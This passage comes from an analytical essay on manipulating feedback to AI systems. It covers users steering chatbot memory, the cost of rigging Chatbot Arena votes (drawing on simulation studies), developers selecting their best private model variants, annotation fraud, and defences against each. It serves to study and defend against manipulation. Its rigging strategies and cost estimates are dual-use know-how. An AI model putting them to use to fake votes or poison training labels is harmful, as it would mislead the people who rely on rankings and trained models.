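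(r_b − (r_a × L − c)) / (r_b − r_a),

where L is the time she spends on the content she wants divided by the time she spends on the tempting content, and c is the cost of pressing the button. The table, calculated from the two formulas, assumes that L is one half and pressing the button costs one point.

| Value of the singer's song (calm song = 10) | Horizon needed without the button | Horizon needed with the button |
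|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 songs | 1.7 songs |
| 8 | 5 songs | 3.5 songs |
| 9.5 | 20 songs | 12.5 songs |

Users have to plan furthest ahead when the tempting content is almost as good as what they want, because steering the system then improves each later recommendation only slightly. They also lose least in those cases if they don't steer.

The button works because it separates giving feedback from choosing what to hear, not because it takes effort to press. If pressing it took no effort, the horizon in the middle row would fall to 3 songs, and people who prefer the singer would still have no reason to press it. A service that wants to know what its users value should therefore make such a button as easy as possible to press.

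Shirali didn't test the model on people. The model assumes that the user knows how much she values each kind of content and that the service knows how each kind of user behaves. A new user of a real service would have to find out what her refusals achieve, and might give up before she saw any benefit.

### Chatbots that remember their users

The experiment and the survey concern music and TikTok. Shirali applies his model to chatbots only in hypothetical examples, such as an engineer who wants a quick answer from a chatbot that earns more from long conversations.

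The same incentive could exist wherever a chatbot adapts to the individual. A user might avoid asking about a friend's illness because she worries that the chatbot will later treat her as if she were ill. But she can also tell the chatbot directly what she wants, which should reduce her need to steer it by changing her behaviour.

Few people seem to tell a chatbot directly what to remember or forget. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined 2,050 entries that ChatGPT had saved about its users. Only 84, or 4%, followed a message in which the researchers detected an explicit request to remember or forget something. ChatGPT had created the rest on its own initiative, although the researchers searched for phrases such as "remember" and "note that", so they would have missed requests worded differently. They would also have missed indirect steering, such as mentioning a preference for short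 answers in the hope that ChatGPT would save it, or keeping quiet about something so that it wouldn't.

In *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025), a study of people who built their own supportive chatbots, one participant suggested a way to block certain memories temporarily and restore them later, because people's emotional states change. With that option, users could discuss a subject today and still keep it out of later conversations. The suggestion shows that this participant had thought about how one conversation would affect later ones, but not that anyone changed what they said.

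*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these studies. For five days, 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot that remembered their earlier conversations, one that had information from a survey they had filled in, or one that had neither. Most changes over the five days came from repeated use rather than personalisation, although people with personalised chatbots shared information and sought advice differently.

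Those differences could have many causes, such as feeling better understood, and the study didn't test whether people were trying to influence later answers. The researchers didn't tell participants which version they had used until the end, so participants had to guess whether the chatbot would remember what they said. To test for strategic behaviour, researchers could adapt the music-player experiment by giving everyone the same chatbot and telling only half that it will use today's conversation to shape tomorrow's answers.

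## How cheaply can feedback be faked or bought?

A user who skips a song to steer her recommendations acts only for herself. Someone else may want to submit false judgments in bulk, to lift a product in a ranking or to change a model that many people use. (Researchers have shown that false user feedback can alter trained models.) It helps to think of this as an investment, which pays when

gain > N × c + F.

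Manipulating feedback costs F + cN, where F is the cost of preparing, N is the number of false judgments needed, and c is the cost of each, including the risk of getting caught. Suppose a higher place in a ranking is worth $50,000 to a company, reaching it takes 10,000 false votes, and preparation costs $1,000. Manipulation is profitable if each vote costs less than $4.90. A defender can raise c or N, and doubling either roughly doubles the total cost. But these defences also burden honest raters, sometimes more than the manipulator.

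### Votes on public leaderboards

The best-measured case is Chatbot Arena, a website later renamed LMArena and then Arena. A visitor asks a question, sees answers from two unnamed AI models and votes for the better one. The site uses the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the votes into scores, scaled so that a model with a 400-point lead over another has ten-to-one odds of winning a vote between them. Arena (2026) reports more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes.

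Developers want a high place in Arena's ranking because customers and investors look at it. Outsiders can also gain, by betting on the ranking in the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket. According to DeFi Rate, these bets settle on Arena's text ranking at a fixed time, so a bettor who manipulates the votes keeps the profit even if later honest votes correct the ranking.

A small number of votes can matter because the leading models are so close. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, report that the top model won only 58% of its comparisons with the model in 20th place. If a model has V honest votes and wins a share w of them, the number of false wins that would raise its share to w′ is

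N = V × (w′ − w) / (1 − w′).

With 10,000 honest votes, going from 50% to 52% takes about 420 false wins. With 100,000 it takes about 4,200.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) estimated the numbers by simulation, using about 1.7 million past votes.

| Simulated change in rank | False votes | Conversations needed |
|---|---|---|
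| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The last column is much larger because the site picks models at random, so a manipulator's target model seldom appears. Huang and colleagues estimate that manipulating a site with no defences would cost about $440 in total, nearly all of it for preparation. This estimate doesn't apply to Chatbot Arena, which already had bot detection and other protections. The site's operators worked with the researchers on further defences and said they knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking, which is only mildly reassuring because a successful attempt would be hard to notice.

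Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found a more efficient strategy, and say that hundreds of false votes can be enough to improve a model's rank. In their idealised simulation, where most of the models started well down the ranking, 20,000 false votes raised a model by about ten places on average, compared with four for the simpler approach. The two papers count differently, so these votes correspond to conversations in the table above. In a smaller but more realistic simulation, with 25 models and imperfect knowledge of which model wrote which answer, the average gain was three to five places.

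The number of false votes needed to manipulate a leaderboard depends heavily on its size. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) found that fewer than 2,000 false votes could move some models up two or three places in a dataset of about 100,000 votes. The number needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of honest votes. Arena's text leaderboard has more than 5 million votes, so a similar change there might take around 100,000 false ones. Its coding and search leaderboards have far fewer votes, so manipulating them would presumably take far fewer false ones. All three papers used simulations, and none estimates what a higher place is worth, so they are better evidence of how much effort manipulation takes than of whether it is worthwhile.

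### Making each false vote more expensive

Huang and colleagues divide the manipulator's bill into three parts:

accounts × cost per account + conversations × cost per conversation + preparation.

Suppose an account costs $1 and the site allows 50 conversations on each. The 206,000 conversations in the table then require 4,120 accounts, which cost $4,120. Cutting the limit to 25 doubles the cost.

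Requiring people to log in works well because a manipulator needs thousands of accounts, while an honest visitor needs only one and already has an email address or phone number to open it with. The site loses some honest visitors, though, and those who stay may ask different questions once they are no longer anonymous. Limits on use are harder to set. Huang and colleagues mention the median visitor's use as a possible limit, but that would restrict the more active half of honest visitors.

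A fee is a poor way to separate manipulators from honest visitors. Charging 5 cents a conversation would cost the manipulator another $10,300, which a company might gladly pay for first place. Honest visitors gain almost nothing from their own votes, so they would leave. With fewer honest votes on the site, a manipulator would need fewer false ones. Puzzles that distinguish people from programs also take up honest visitors' time, so the site has to keep them short.

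The site could also refuse to count votes on questions it has seen before. Huang and colleagues estimate that this would cost a manipulator about $2.20 for each of the 206,000 conversations, or roughly $450,000 in total. They assume the manipulator prepares separately for every question, which Min and colleagues found wasn't always necessary, so the true cost may be much lower. The rule would also discard honest votes, because many people ask the same questions.

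The site could also wait a few weeks before counting votes from new accounts. This would give it time to look for suspicious patterns, and the manipulator would have to spend money without knowing whether the manipulation will work. But rankings of newly released models, which are probably the ones people most want to see, would take longer to settle.

### Making more false votes necessary

The simplest way to raise N is to collect more honest votes. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site began counting votes in May 2026 from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons between two models. These votes brought two new biases. People favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model used earlier in the conversation. Arena now adjusts the scores for both.

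A site can also give more weight to voters with a good record. Suppose newcomers cast 600 of 1,000 honest votes, and the site counts each newcomer's vote as a tenth of a vote. The honest votes then add up to 460, and a manipulator using new accounts needs 4.6 times as many votes as before. The increase is less than tenfold because honest newcomers lose influence too. Their share of the result falls from 60% to 13%, which is a serious loss if newcomers use AI differently from regulars.

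Methods that resist exaggeration by genuine raters give less protection against one person posing as several. In the earlier example with ideals of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, the third rater couldn't shift the median by exaggerating, but she can move it to 0.7 by adding two false raters who also report 0.7. The median also gives little protection in a larger group if opinions are widely spread. Suppose the reports of 100 honest raters are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and ten false raters all report 1. The average rises from 0.5 to about 0.545 and the median to about 0.55. A strategyproof rule only limits what a rater can do with one report, so the developer still needs identity checks to stop her from submitting several.

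Another approach is to filter out suspicious votes. Min and colleagues tested a filter that removes a vote if it goes against a model that the existing scores strongly favour. Even at the strictest setting they tried, which removed votes for any model with less than a 30% chance of winning, their best rigging strategies raised a model by six or seven places, compared with nine or ten at the loosest. The filter also removes honest votes from people in the minority. If 75% of people prefer one model and 25% the other, the strictest setting discards every vote from the 25%, so all the new votes that remain favour the first model.

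Sites can look for suspicious voters rather than suspicious votes. The statistical test that Huang and colleagues propose flags 1% of honest voters by design. It works well against crude manipulation but much less well against someone who has adapted to it. Publishing slightly inaccurate scores makes such people easier to detect but gives everyone who consults the ranking worse information.

Fleisig and colleagues tested a scoring rule meant to stop developers from raising one model's rank by adding others to the leaderboard. The rule gives more weight to wins by models near the top. With it, the largest possible gain fell from 15 places to 8, but the average possible gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81.

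### Developers who choose what to submit

A developer can improve its leaderboard position without false votes by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best score, which will be partly luck. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied 2 million comparisons from January 2024 to April 2025. They argue that Chatbot Arena let a small group of companies do this through an undisclosed policy. In the most extreme case they report, one company tested 27 private versions.

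LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. It says that the policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could test as many versions as the site had capacity for, and that larger companies test more versions because they develop more. It also rejects a claim that private testing can add 100 points to a score, saying that the figure came from a simulation with an arbitrary amount of random variation. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive.

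The estimate of 11 points seems reasonable. With 3,000 votes, a score has a typical random error of about 6 points, so the luckiest of 50 identical models would score about 14 points too high. LMArena's claim that the effect is minimal is less convincing. In the ranking that Hays and colleagues describe, the top model would beat the twentieth 58% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 56 points. The top 20 models were therefore only 3 points apart on average, and an extra 11 points would move a model up nearly four places, at least until enough new votes came in.

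The two sides also disagree about identical copies. Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice and got scores of 1069 and 1054. LMArena replied that the difference is noise because the margins of error overlap. That is correct, but a developer that submits several copies benefits from this noise, because the ranking has no ties and the developer can advertise whichever copy scores highest.

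Hays and colleagues propose asking each developer to rank its own models in advance. If the votes contradict the developer's order, the models involved all get the lowest of their scores. For example, a developer might submit two copies of a model and rank copy A above copy B. If A scores 1069 and B scores 1054, A keeps its 1069. If A scores 1054 and B scores 1069, both get 1054. In both cases A gets the score it earned itself, so the developer gains nothing by adding B. This holds only approximately, because each new model slightly affects the others' scores. If an honest developer ranks two different models wrongly, the better one may be marked down. In simulations, though, the method made the overall ranking more accurate even when developers made some mistakes.

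New votes remove luck, but they don't help if a developer has designed a version specifically to please voters. In April 2025, Meta submitted an experimental version of its Llama 4 model to LMArena, where it reached second place. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, users noticed that the public version lacked its expressive, emoji-filled style. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the version was customised for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). Voters, even if they were honest, were judging a different model from the one people could use.

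Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the site's rules as of late October 2026, requires developers who want a score published before release to confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one they will release. The site removes the model if it differs. Developers may still test several versions privately, but scores based on those tests count as preliminary until the released model has collected "enough fresh votes". In its 2025 reply, the site promised 2,000 new votes where a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, but the 2026 rules give no number. The April 2026 version, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, also let developers choose a public model's standing instructions, which the October version no longer mentions.

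### Fraud in paid annotation

A person who submits worthless labels for money usually doesn't care what the model learns. The company pays her per label, so she earns more by submitting more. Suppose she gets 50 cents a label and submits 200 before the company's quality checks catch her. If a false account cost her $20, she makes $80 and can start again under another name. Better quality checks reduce the number of labels she is paid for, and identity checks make it more expensive for her to return.

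Delaying payment is more effective here than on a leaderboard. If the company pays only after checking the whole batch, she loses her $20. But honest annotators must also wait for their wages, and some will fail the checks by bad luck. If 5% of honest batches fail, annotators lose an average of $5 for every $100 they earn. Identity checks can also exclude capable people who lack the right documents.

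Inc. magazine reported in 2025, citing internal documents, that unqualified contributors had flooded a project that the labelling company Scale AI ran for Google, and that some had submitted gibberish or chatbot text. Scale AI disputed the report and said it had safeguards to remove spam before customers received the data. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can catch most spam and still pay for a lot of it. The report doesn't establish how common such fraud is across the industry.

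### How far does the comparison with fake reviews go?

Research on fake product reviews has the advantage of studying real markets. *Promotional Reviews* (Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier, 2014) compared hotel reviews on TripAdvisor, where anyone could post, with those on Expedia, where only customers who had booked a stay could. Hotels with more to gain from faking had a larger share of five-star reviews on TripAdvisor than on Expedia, and their neighbours had more bad reviews there. The investment model predicts this, because a fake review on Expedia costs at least the price of a room.

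Requiring a purchase doesn't stop all fake reviews. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) followed Amazon products whose sellers recruited reviewers through private online groups. Ratings and sales rose for a while. After the sellers stopped recruiting, average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews grew, which suggests that many of the products were poor.

AI feedback is harder to manipulate than product reviews in some ways and easier in others. A reviewer can choose which product to review, but a leaderboard voter has to take whichever two models the site offers, which is why 3,127 useful votes took 206,000 conversations. But chatting is free, so a leaderboard has no equivalent of a verified purchase. Disappointed buyers' one-star reviews also lower a product's rating as soon as they appear, whereas later honest feedback doesn't correct a model trained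 on false labels until the developer retrains it.
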